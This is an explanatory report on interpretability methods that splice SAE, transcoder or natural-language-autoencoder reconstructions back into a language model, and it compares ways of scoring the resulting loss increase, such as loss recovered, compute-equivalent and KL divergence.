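# Splicing reconstructed activations back into a model as a test of explanation faithfulness

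## Activations, explainers and the replacement test

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms many times before predicting the next word. Nobody decided in advance what these numbers should stand for, so researchers have built tools that turn activations into something a person can read, either a short list of labelled components or, more recently, a few paragraphs of English. In this report, such a tool is called an explainer, and the language model under study is called the target model.

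Many explainers can also work in reverse, using only the readable version to rebuild an approximation of the original activation, called the reconstruction. To test an explanation, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the target model is running and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Whether the explanation is faithful if the model barely gets worse depends on what "faithful" means, and people in the field use the word in at least three different ways.

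### The forward pass and the loss

Almost every large language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (512 in Pythia-70M, a small research model). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then brings in a weighted mix of information from their vectors. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length.

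Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which simplify to

$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier positions})$

$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$

The vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every attention and MLP part so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. An activation can be the residual stream at some layer and position, the output of a single part before it joins the sum, or the values of the neurons inside an MLP.

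After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes the forward pass. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. Cross-entropy is the average of this loss over a large body of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats and a probability of 0.4 gives 0.916, so an intervention that lowers the right token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the loss at that position by 0.223 nats. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens.

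### Three kinds of explainer

Reading a network neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions overlapping a little. If so, an explainer has to find those directions.

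A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code has many more entries than $x$, and nearly all of them are zero. The decoder multiplies each active entry by that entry's direction and adds the results to a bias, giving $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$. In the standard version, training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the code, which keeps the code sparse. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely represented the activations of 512 neurons as a code of 4,096 entries. Arabic script made up 0.13% of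 the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of these entries was active. People attach labels like "Arabic script" afterwards, by looking at the text on which an entry is active. The decoder doesn't use these labels, so the reconstruction depends only on the numerical code.

A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE, but it uses a sparse code to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it replaces a computation rather than reconstructing a state. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this because an ordinary MLP mixes so many neurons that tracing a path through it is nearly impossible. With transcoders, part of the strength of a connection between two entries comes directly from the weights and is the same for every input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer version, which reads the input of one MLP and is trained jointly to predict contributions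 to the outputs of all later MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders and called the result a replacement model. The term also refers more generally to a target model in which an explainer's substitutes have replaced one or more components.

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in the slot where a word's vector would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a vector. The two models train together to bring that vector close to the original activation. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet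 whose first line was about grabbing a carrot. Before it wrote the second line, the verbalizer's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the couplet then ended with that word. Unlike an SAE's labels, the NLA's text is what the reconstruction is made from.

### The splice, step by step

All these explainers end in a vector that fits some slot in the target model, and a splice needs nothing more. For an SAE or an NLA it goes like this:

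1. Run the target model on a large sample of text and record its average cross-entropy.
2. Run it on the same text again, stop at the chosen layer, and take the activation at each token position.
3. Encode each activation with the explainer, into a sparse code or a passage of text.
4. Rebuild an activation from the code alone.
5. Put this reconstruction where the original activation was.
6. Let the remaining layers run on it, with their weights unchanged, through to the next-token probabilities.
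7. Compute the average cross-entropy again and subtract the figure from step 1. The difference is the loss increase.

With a transcoder, the middle steps change slightly. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and its prediction replaces the MLP's output, so the MLP is no longer part of the calculation. Dunefsky and colleagues test their transcoders this way.

In an early test, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction. Perplexity on the Pile, a large public collection of text, rose from 25 to 40. Loss therefore rose by 0.47 nats, from about 3.22 to 3.69, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 1 in 25 to 1 in 40. Cunningham and colleagues took this as a shortcoming of their SAE and a sign that its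 dictionary of directions had missed some of the information in the layer.

The effect of a splice depends on its location as well as the quality of the reconstruction. A splice into the residual stream replaces the whole running sum at that depth, so the later layers receive only the reconstruction. A splice at the output of one MLP replaces only one term of the sum, so even a poor reconstruction may do little damage. A raw figure in nats is therefore hard to judge without a baseline, and researchers usually rescale it.

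### How the test became standard

The practice dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write short English explanations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe the scoring. Another model predicted from the explanation how active the neuron would be on each token. For the strictest score, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real values with these predictions and compared GPT-2 XL's output probabilities before and after. This score took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation between predicted and real values, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

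The SAE papers, including the one with the Pythia result, followed in September and October. Bricken and colleagues found that in a one-layer model, replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's output raised the loss 21% as much as setting those activations to zero did. They warned readers to take the number with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they did not think all their directions were cleanly interpretable. By 2024 the splice was established practice. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI paper that scaled SAEs up to GPT-4, and credited all three of these works.

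The splice test caught on because it needs no labels for a model's internal features. No ground-truth labels for these features exist, which is why researchers train SAEs on stand-in measures like sparsity and reconstruction error, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*. The splice test works with any text, because the text itself supplies the right answer for each next token. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) sees much the same appeal in the simpler check that NLAs rely on, which compares the reconstruction with the original vector. That check needs no labels or human involvement, and it gives a number for every explanation.

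Another reason is that the test takes little compute, at least for SAEs and transcoders. Encoding and decoding an activation takes little more than two matrix multiplications, so the whole test takes about as long as running the target model over the text twice. NLAs need more compute because the verbalizer has to generate a passage for each activation.

Splicing also measures what the model can still do with the reconstructed activations. Squared distance between vectors treats errors in every direction alike, but the later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Gao and colleagues therefore look at the model's loss, since an autoencoder that leaves some error may be missing the features that matter most for behaviour. An ordinary SAE trains only on activations, with no information about what the later layers do with them, so if those layers still work when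 they receive its output, that is evidence from outside the training objective. Bricken and colleagues check the downstream effects of single features for the same reason.

The splice test is not always independent of how the SAE was trained, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggested training SAEs to minimise the change in the model's outputs, and Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Braun and others to train on the KL divergence, which measures how much the splice changes the next-token probabilities. For an SAE trained this way, a small loss increase is roughly what the training optimised for. It still shows how well the substitute works, but it is much weaker as independent confirmation.

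### Three things called faithfulness

Papers that report a small loss increase often conclude that the explainer is faithful. The word covers properties that can come apart.

Behavioural faithfulness means that the model with the substitute in place does what the original did. Dunefsky and colleagues use the word in this sense when they define a transcoder's faithfulness as the difference between two losses. The term is used loosely, though, and the same paper calls the squared distance in the training objective a "faithfulness loss". Research on circuits, the small subnetworks that account for a model's behaviour on one task, uses a similar notion. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a circuit is faithful if one can knock out the rest of the network without changing how well the model does the task. A splice measures behavioural faithfulness directly, on whatever text the experimenter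 chose.

An explanation is descriptively faithful if it is true of the activation. For an SAE, this depends on whether the labels are accurate, for example whether the entry marked "Arabic script" really tracks Arabic script. For an NLA, one can check the text sentence by sentence. Dingeto judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it, and deliberately leaves aside whether the text describes the computation that follows. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use a broader definition that includes what the activation does. They argue that a successful round trip from activation to text and back shows only that the text carries enough information to pick out the right activation, which it can do while describing that activation wrongly.

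A true explanation can also score badly. "This passage is about cooking" may accurately describe an activation but contain far too little information to reconstruct it, so splicing in the reconstruction would increase the model's loss a lot. The score therefore doesn't show whether an explanation is true.

A substitute is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the component it replaces. This matters most for transcoders, because people use them to trace how a model arrives at an answer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses sorting algorithms to explain why a substitute with the right outputs may still be unfaithful, since many different algorithms produce the same sorted list.

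## Turning a loss increase into a score

Researchers use several formulas to turn the two cross-entropies from a splice into a measure of behavioural faithfulness, and the choice of formula can affect the score as much as the quality of the explainer does. The same splice can score 91% or 33% depending on what it is compared with.

### Loss increase and loss recovered

With $L_{\text{orig}}$ for the cross-entropy without the splice and $L_{\text{splice}}$ for the cross-entropy with it, the loss increase is

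$\Delta L = L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}$

The original model can't predict text with certainty, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave a loss above zero. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract the original loss.

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 nats and the splice raises it to 3.0. Perplexity then goes from 7.4 to 20.1, so the model is clearly worse. But we can't tell from the 1-nat increase alone whether the reconstruction kept most of what mattered in the activation or hardly any.

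Loss recovered puts the damage on a scale by comparing it with the damage from removing the activation altogether. Researchers run the model a third time, with a vector that carries no information about the text in the activation's place. They call this ablation, and it gives a third loss, $L_{\text{abl}}$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the loss recovered as

$R = 1 - \dfrac{L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$

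and use a vector of zeros for the ablation. An explainer that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs every activation exactly scores 100%. Karvonen and colleagues write the formula differently in SAEBench, as $(L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{abl}})/(L_{\text{orig}} - L_{\text{abl}})$, but it is the same quantity. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, where the splice did 21% as much damage as zeroing the activations, the loss recovered was 79%.

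If zeroing the activation in the invented example raises the loss by 11 nats, to 13.0, while the splice raises it by only 1 nat, the loss recovered is $1 - 1/11$, or about 91%.

### What to put in place of the activation

The zeroed model's loss of 13 nats is worse than the 10.8 nats it would get by spreading its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Its later layers were never trained on such an input, so it often assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Most of the 11-nat scale therefore covers losses that no working language model has, and any reconstruction that leaves the model roughly functional will score near the top.

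The usual alternative is mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average activation over a sample of text. This often does much less damage than zeroing. An MLP may add a large constant vector to the residual stream, and later layers may depend on it. Zeroing the MLP's output removes this vector along with the information specific to the text, while mean ablation removes only that information.

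Suppose mean ablation in the example gives a loss of 3.5. The possible damage is now 1.5 nats instead of 11, so the loss recovered falls to $1 - 1/1.5$, or 33%, even though the explainer and the model are the same. A worse explainer that raised the loss to 5.0 would score 73% against the zero baseline and −100% against the mean. The 73% looks respectable, but the model would do better with the same fixed vector at every position than with that explainer's output.

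A mean-ablation loss as low as 3.5 nats is only realistic when other information about the text still reaches the later layers, as it does when the mean replaces the output of a single MLP. If the mean replaces the whole residual stream at every position, the later layers receive no information about the text, and the best the model can do is predict each token by its overall frequency. If that gives a loss of 7.5 nats, the same splice, which adds 1 nat, scores 82%. Mean ablation is therefore a stricter baseline here too, but it can still give an explainer of the residual stream too high a score.

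Some researchers who use zero ablation have reservations about it. In comments on the April 2024 announcement of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper, co-author Neel Nanda called the zero baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, said they had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Zero ablation is also easier to explain, because mean ablation requires specifying how the mean is computed, such as which texts are used and whether each position gets its own average.

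Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that, to find out how well a model could do without a component, one should change only that component's value, and the new value should be "devoid of information about the input". Zero and the mean both meet this condition, so it doesn't decide between them. Li and Janson's own method uses the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. If the best constant in the example gave a loss of 3.2, the splice would score 17%. This baseline gives the lowest score of the three, but a score of 0% has a clear meaning: the explainer's reconstructions produce the same loss as the best constant.

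### Why the percentages don't compare

If the model, site, text and baseline are fixed, the denominator of loss recovered is constant, so the score ranks explainers in the same order as the raw loss increase. Nanda made this point in defence of the Gated SAE results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues were comparing their new design with the standard one at the same site, so the choice of baseline can't change which design scores better.

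Comparisons between sites need separate treatment. Conmy observed that splicing in an attention SAE hardly affects the loss, an MLP SAE affects it more, and residual stream SAEs affect it most. Ablating these sites also tends to raise the loss in a similar order. The invented figures below follow this pattern, with an original loss of 2.0 nats throughout.

| Site of the splice | Spliced loss | Zero-ablated loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
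|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of one attention layer | 2.02 | 2.05 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Output of one MLP | 2.05 | 2.20 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Residual stream | 3.00 | 13.00 | 1.00 | 91% |

The percentages rank these splices in the reverse order of the harm they do. The residual stream splice gets the best score even though it raises the loss fifty times as much as the attention splice. The percentages correctly reflect that the attention explainer lost a larger share of what its site contributed, but they would mislead someone who wants to know how far the spliced model can stand in for the original. The same reversal can happen between two layers of one model if zeroing does more damage at one than at the other.

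Papers also differ in the formula itself. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses a score with no ablation in it at all:

$CE_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \dfrac{L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}}} = 2 - \dfrac{L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{orig}}}$

The running example scores 50% on this measure. The score depends on the size of the increase relative to the original loss, so a model with a higher original loss scores better for the same increase. For example, a rise from 4.0 to 5.0 scores 75%. The author warns about this and tells readers not to compare magnitudes across papers without converting them.

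Converting between a score $R$ and a loss increase is easy if the paper gives all the losses. The loss increase is $(1 - R)(L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}})$, so the score alone is not enough to work it out. A score of 95% corresponds to an increase of 0.55 nats if ablation raises the loss by 11 nats, and 0.01 nats if ablation raises it by 0.2. Conmy said that the updated version of the Gated SAE paper would list all the cross-entropy figures, so that anyone could rescale them as they wished.

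### The damage in units of training compute

In the same discussion, Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's SAE study, asked whether recovering 90% against a zero baseline meant much. He thought GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by that measure, although it has a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. He suggested asking instead how much less compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the spliced one.

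Let $L(C)$ be the loss that an ordinary model reaches after pretraining with an amount of compute $C$, and let $C_{\text{orig}}$ be the compute used to train the target model. The compute-equivalent score is

$\dfrac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C_{\text{orig}}}, \quad \text{where } L(C_{\text{eq}}) = L_{\text{splice}}$

Gao and colleagues used this measure in their 2024 paper. They trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4's residual stream, about five sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper gives the 10% figure in its main text and the 98.2% figure in a footnote, "for completeness".

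These two figures sound contradictory, but the shape of $L(C)$ reconciles them. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute towards a floor $E$, which no amount of compute gets below:

$L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha}$

Setting $L(C_{\text{eq}})$ equal to the spliced loss and solving gives

$\dfrac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\dfrac{L_{\text{orig}} - E}{L_{\text{splice}} - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$

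With the illustrative values $E = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, which are within the range of published scaling laws, a rise of 0.12 nats from a loss of 2.0 lowers the compute-equivalent score to 10%. The same rise leaves 98.9% of the loss recovered when measured against a zero-ablated loss of 13.0. The two scores differ this much because small improvements in loss near the floor take very large amounts of training. The 1-nat splice from the running example recovers 91% of the loss but is equivalent to less than one ten-thousandth of the original compute.

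### Bushnaq's objection and the replies

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq made the general case against loss recovered. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer of the residual stream usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than 10% or 1% of the compute. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's, at 10%. He guessed that most SAEs fell between 1% and 10%, or lower, though he had trouble converting most papers' scores and could not rule out exceptions. Tracing a computation through several layers requires splicing at all of them, which may do more damage.

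Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field hadn't noticed this because papers report loss on a linear scale. He pointed out that going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. On the illustrative curve above, a half-nat rise from 2.0 leaves a model with about 0.15% of its original compute, while the same rise from 4.5 leaves it with a third. Raw losses can be misread in the same way, but he thought loss recovered was more misleading because readers also need the original and ablated losses to interpret it, and papers don't always report them.

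The loss can rise only slightly even when an SAE has missed much of what the model represents. If an SAE captured half of a model's features, or only a tenth, the loss might still rise by only a fraction of a nat, because common, easy predictions make up so much of ordinary text. For scale, 0.3 nats on the Pile is roughly the gap between the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models.

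Few of those who answered disputed the damage, but they disagreed about whether compute is a practical unit. In the thread under Rajamanoharan and colleagues' announcement, Conmy complained that the measure takes a lot of compute to calculate, because it requires knowing how smaller models perform as well as having the SAE and the target model. Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. Gao seems right about the compute where such a family exists, since one fits the curve only once and can then score another SAE by reading a point off it.

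Nanda worried about precision, which is harder to address. In the illustrative formula, lowering the floor $E$ from 1.7 to 1.5 raises the score of the 1-nat splice more than tenfold, from about 0.006% to about 0.07%, even though every measured loss stays the same. Real scaling curves have this kind of uncertainty, and it matters more the closer a model's loss is to the floor, so a compute-equivalent score is best read as an order of magnitude.

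Conmy also objected that the measure transfers badly between sites, since an attention splice will always show a small loss of compute and a residual stream splice a large one. He withdrew this objection after Gao's reply, because the compute number can be rescaled against an ablation baseline, just as the loss is. Gao thought the difficulty would affect any measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Compute therefore doesn't solve the problem of comparing sites, but it does give a reader some idea of how bad the damage is in absolute terms, which loss recovered can't.

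The 10% figure is based only on average loss, and two models with the same average loss can fail on different things. It doesn't mean that the SAE captured 10% of GPT-4's features, or that the spliced GPT-4 behaved like a smaller model in every respect. Bushnaq was unsure that compute was the right unit, and suggested as an alternative the number of parameters that a model trained on the same amount of text would need to reach the spliced loss. He also thought researchers should spend some time talking to the degraded model to find out how it had become worse.

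### What evaluations report now

The compute measure hasn't replaced the simpler scores. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues still used loss recovered with a zero baseline in a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs trained on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. A zero baseline inflates scores most at sites like the residual stream, though reconstruction is only one of several things they test. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) instead plots interpretability against the raw increase in cross-entropy, which avoids the need to choose a baseline when comparing explainers of the same model.

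In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) reported that splicing significantly increased cross-entropy even with SAEs trained using gradients from the language model. To reduce this increase, they left the SAE unchanged and fine-tuned the language model around it with small low-rank changes to its weights. This can lower the loss without making the reconstruction any closer to the original activation. A score from the adapted model therefore isn't comparable to scores from ordinary splices, in which the remaining layers keep their original weights.

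The 2026 score that divides by the original loss adds another scale. There is still no standard measure of the damage a splice does, and a percentage is almost impossible to interpret without its baseline and raw losses.

### Every token, or only the right one

All the scores so far start from the probability of one token at each position, the one that actually came next. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. If the original model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the spliced model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence at that position is

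$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \dfrac{p(t)}{q(t)}$

and researchers average it over positions. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Top-1 agreement is a cruder check, the share of $N$ positions at which both models have the same favourite token:

$A = \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_t p_i(t) = \arg\max_t q_i(t)\right]$

Here the bracketed term is 1 if the favourites match and 0 if they don't. Top-1 agreement is easy to understand but discards a lot of information. A token whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.4 may remain the favourite, so the measure doesn't change, while a tiny shift that swaps two nearly tied top tokens counts as a full disagreement.

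Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the two models give these probabilities for the last word:

| Next word | Original model | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sydney | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The loss increase is zero because Canberra has the same probability in both columns, so the loss recovered is 100%. But the top token is Sydney in the original model and Melbourne in the spliced model, and the KL divergence is 0.10 nats.

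KL and the loss increase are closely related. At each position, the loss increase is $\ln(p/q)$ for the token that came next, where $p$ is the original model's probability for that token and $q$ is the spliced model's. KL is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over all possible next tokens, weighted by $p$. If the text were a random sample from the original model, the two would be equal on average. They differ where the original model's probabilities don't match the actual distribution of the text.

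Averaging can also hide changes in loss that cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes this for a related test, which checks a hypothesis about a network by swapping in activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the swaps improve predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others, the average loss can recover fully even though the hypothesis is false. The same could happen with a splice. If the right token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 at one position and rises from 0.4 to 0.8 at another, the loss changes by +0.69 and −0.69 nats, and the average stays the same. KL can't cancel because it is never negative. Here it is at least 0.10 nats at the first position and 0.38 at the second.

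Despite these examples, there is a serious argument for using loss. Some of what a model does may be noise. The exact split between Sydney and Melbourne may depend on accidents of training that nobody wants explained, and an explainer that had to reproduce every such accident might need a much longer code. But if the splice lowers the probability of the correct token, it has probably lost something the model was using. A reply in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that researchers sometimes set out to explain only a single average, in which case a test that also required them to explain everything else about the outputs would be too strict.

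KL divergence partly addresses the concern about noise, because it weights each token by its original probability, so the long tail of unlikely tokens usually contributes little. But there is no agreed threshold for harmless divergence, and KL is no easier to compare across models than loss. A large model may have so many overlapping mechanisms that a splice could destroy most of them and still leave the common predictions about right, so 0.1 nats of KL in GPT-4 may reflect far more lost structure than 0.1 nats in GPT-2.

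KL is still the better measure of behavioural faithfulness, because the original model's mistakes are part of its behaviour. If a model answers that Sydney is Australia's capital, a substitute that answers Melbourne doesn't help explain why. Li and Janson likewise score ablations by comparing the altered model's predictions with the full model's instead of with the true labels. The loss increase remains useful because it measures harm to performance on the task the model was trained for, and because the compute-equivalent score requires the spliced loss.

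KL and the loss increase often move together. Gao and colleagues found that as they made their SAEs larger at a fixed number of active entries, each measure followed a clean power law in the squared reconstruction error. The relationship depended on the kind of SAE, however. Their design, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code, increased the loss less than other designs with the same squared error. The relationship also broke down in some cases, for example when they changed $k$ after training.

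## Why reconstruction errors of equal size do unequal harm

Two SAEs can have the same squared error and still raise the loss by different amounts, as Gao and colleagues found when they compared designs. The later layers are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others, which squared error doesn't account for. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls this an "objective-metric mismatch", because an SAE that minimises squared error need not preserve the distances that matter for the model's predictions.

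### Error times gradient

Write $e = \hat{x} - x$ for the error, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Each entry of $g$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of $x$ rises. For a small error, the loss changes by roughly

$\Delta L \approx g \cdot e = \|g\| \, \|e\| \cos\theta$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the error and the gradient. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the error has length 2, the loss can change by anything from −0.2 to +0.2 nats, depending only on the angle. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions lie almost at right angles to any given one. Activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small have 768 entries, and the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.04, so a random error of length 2 would usually change the loss by less than 0.01 nats.

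This approximation is much less useful for averages. If the errors have nothing to do with the gradient, $g \cdot e$ is negative about as often as it is positive, so over a large body of text the predicted changes cancel. Real splices nearly always raise the average loss. For KL divergence, the first-order term is always zero, because KL can't be negative and is already at its minimum when there is no error. The damage first appears in the second-order term:

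$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top G\, e$

Here $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, carried back from the output to the layer. It measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a small step in each direction. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the formula with small steps at three depths in 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

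Suppose the sensitivity is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An error of length 0.3 then produces a KL of 0.18 nats in the first direction and 0.00045 nats in the second, although the squared error is the same.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, write the same quantity as half the mean squared error times the average sensitivity in the directions of the errors. Their experiments show that a large error can coincide with low sensitivity. They broke the activations of seven models into components, learned which ones to keep, and spliced those back in. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for guessing the mean activation every time and 1 for an exact reconstruction. The typical FVE was 0.785 when they chose components to reconstruct the activation,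 and the KL was 0.9% of the original loss. Choosing components to preserve the model's predictions instead lowered the typical FVE to 0.041, but the KL was still only 2% of the original loss. They used one token position per sequence, so these figures aren't comparable to those from a splice at every position.

### When the error is large

The formula for KL holds for small steps, but SAE errors often aren't small. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved layer 6 activations along the direction of an SAE's error by lengths from 0 to 101. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The KL typically stayed low at first, then rose roughly linearly with distance.

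Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in an *Interim research report* on GPT-2, called the flat stretch an "activation plateau" and proposed that real activations should resist small perturbations. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes regions of activation space in which the output hardly changes, and these appear to be much larger than the polytopes within which a network's computation is exactly linear. The harm from a large error therefore depends partly on whether the error crosses the edge of such a region. Sensitivities measured at the starting point may not show whether it does.

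Reconstructions may not have the same protection. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE directions lacked the plateaus found around real activations, even when they imitated some statistics of real ones. A reconstruction is also a sum of SAE directions, so it may be less stable than the activation it replaces. But its latent values come from a real input, so the result may not carry over.

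### Gurnee's random vectors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. He used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with codes 32 times as long as the activations, and ran them on 2 million tokens of text. At each position he measured the distance $\epsilon$ between the activation and its reconstruction. He then picked a random point at that distance from the activation and spliced it in instead of the reconstruction. If only distance mattered, the two splices would do equal damage.

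The SAE raised the mean loss 2 to 4 times as much as the random vectors did, and its KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. The gap appeared at every layer.

Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations for the gap between SAE errors and random errors. SAEs of that period tended to produce reconstructions that were too short, but this shrinkage didn't account for the gap. A few tokens with very high KL didn't explain it either, since the whole distribution of KL values was higher for the SAE. To test whether the SAE's errors at neighbouring positions reinforced each other, which independent random errors would not do, he replaced only the activation at token 32 in 16,000 texts. Both kinds of splice did less damage, but the SAE's KL at that position was still more than twice that of the random errors. The same was true at the next position for every layer except layer 11.

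These averages combine results that varied widely between tokens. At layer 6, Gurnee compared individual tokens' reconstructions with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, but many others did far more. He found no obvious pattern in which tokens had this excess damage. Token frequency made no difference, but tokens with a large excess at one layer tended to have a large excess at others. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL was only 0.9 to 1.7 times the random baseline, which he had expected because such a splice replaces only one layer's contribution.

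Gurnee called the errors pathological. He thought they were systematic and that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful in the behavioural sense.

### A fairer baseline

The formula for KL suggests why random vectors do so little damage. If an error of length $\epsilon$ is equally likely to point in any direction in $d$ dimensions, the average value of $e^\top G e$ is $\epsilon^2\,\text{tr}(G)/d$, which is the squared length times the average sensitivity of all directions. This average is tiny if most directions hardly matter. If 10 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small had a sensitivity of 1 and the rest had none, a random error would put on average about 1.3% of its squared length in those 10 directions. An error of the same length that put 5% there would do almost four times as much damage, even though the other 95% would have no effect.

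Real models don't divide so neatly, but they are still much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Picozzi found that at the final read-out, where the model turns its last vector into probabilities, sensitivity falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank between about the 2nd and the 80th most sensitive directions. Real activations are also spread very unevenly across directions. An SAE's error is the part of a real activation that it failed to rebuild, so we would expect the error to be larger in the directions where activations vary more.

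Gurnee and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who had used a similar baseline, both knew of this weakness. Heimersheim and Mendel tried to fix it by moving each activation $x$ towards another activation $x'$, either a real one or a random one with a matching mean and covariance. But this adds a multiple of $x' - x$, which removes part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal makes the perturbation more damaging, so the comparison with SAE errors is unfair. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is a mixture of features with no component that specifically cancels the original activation.

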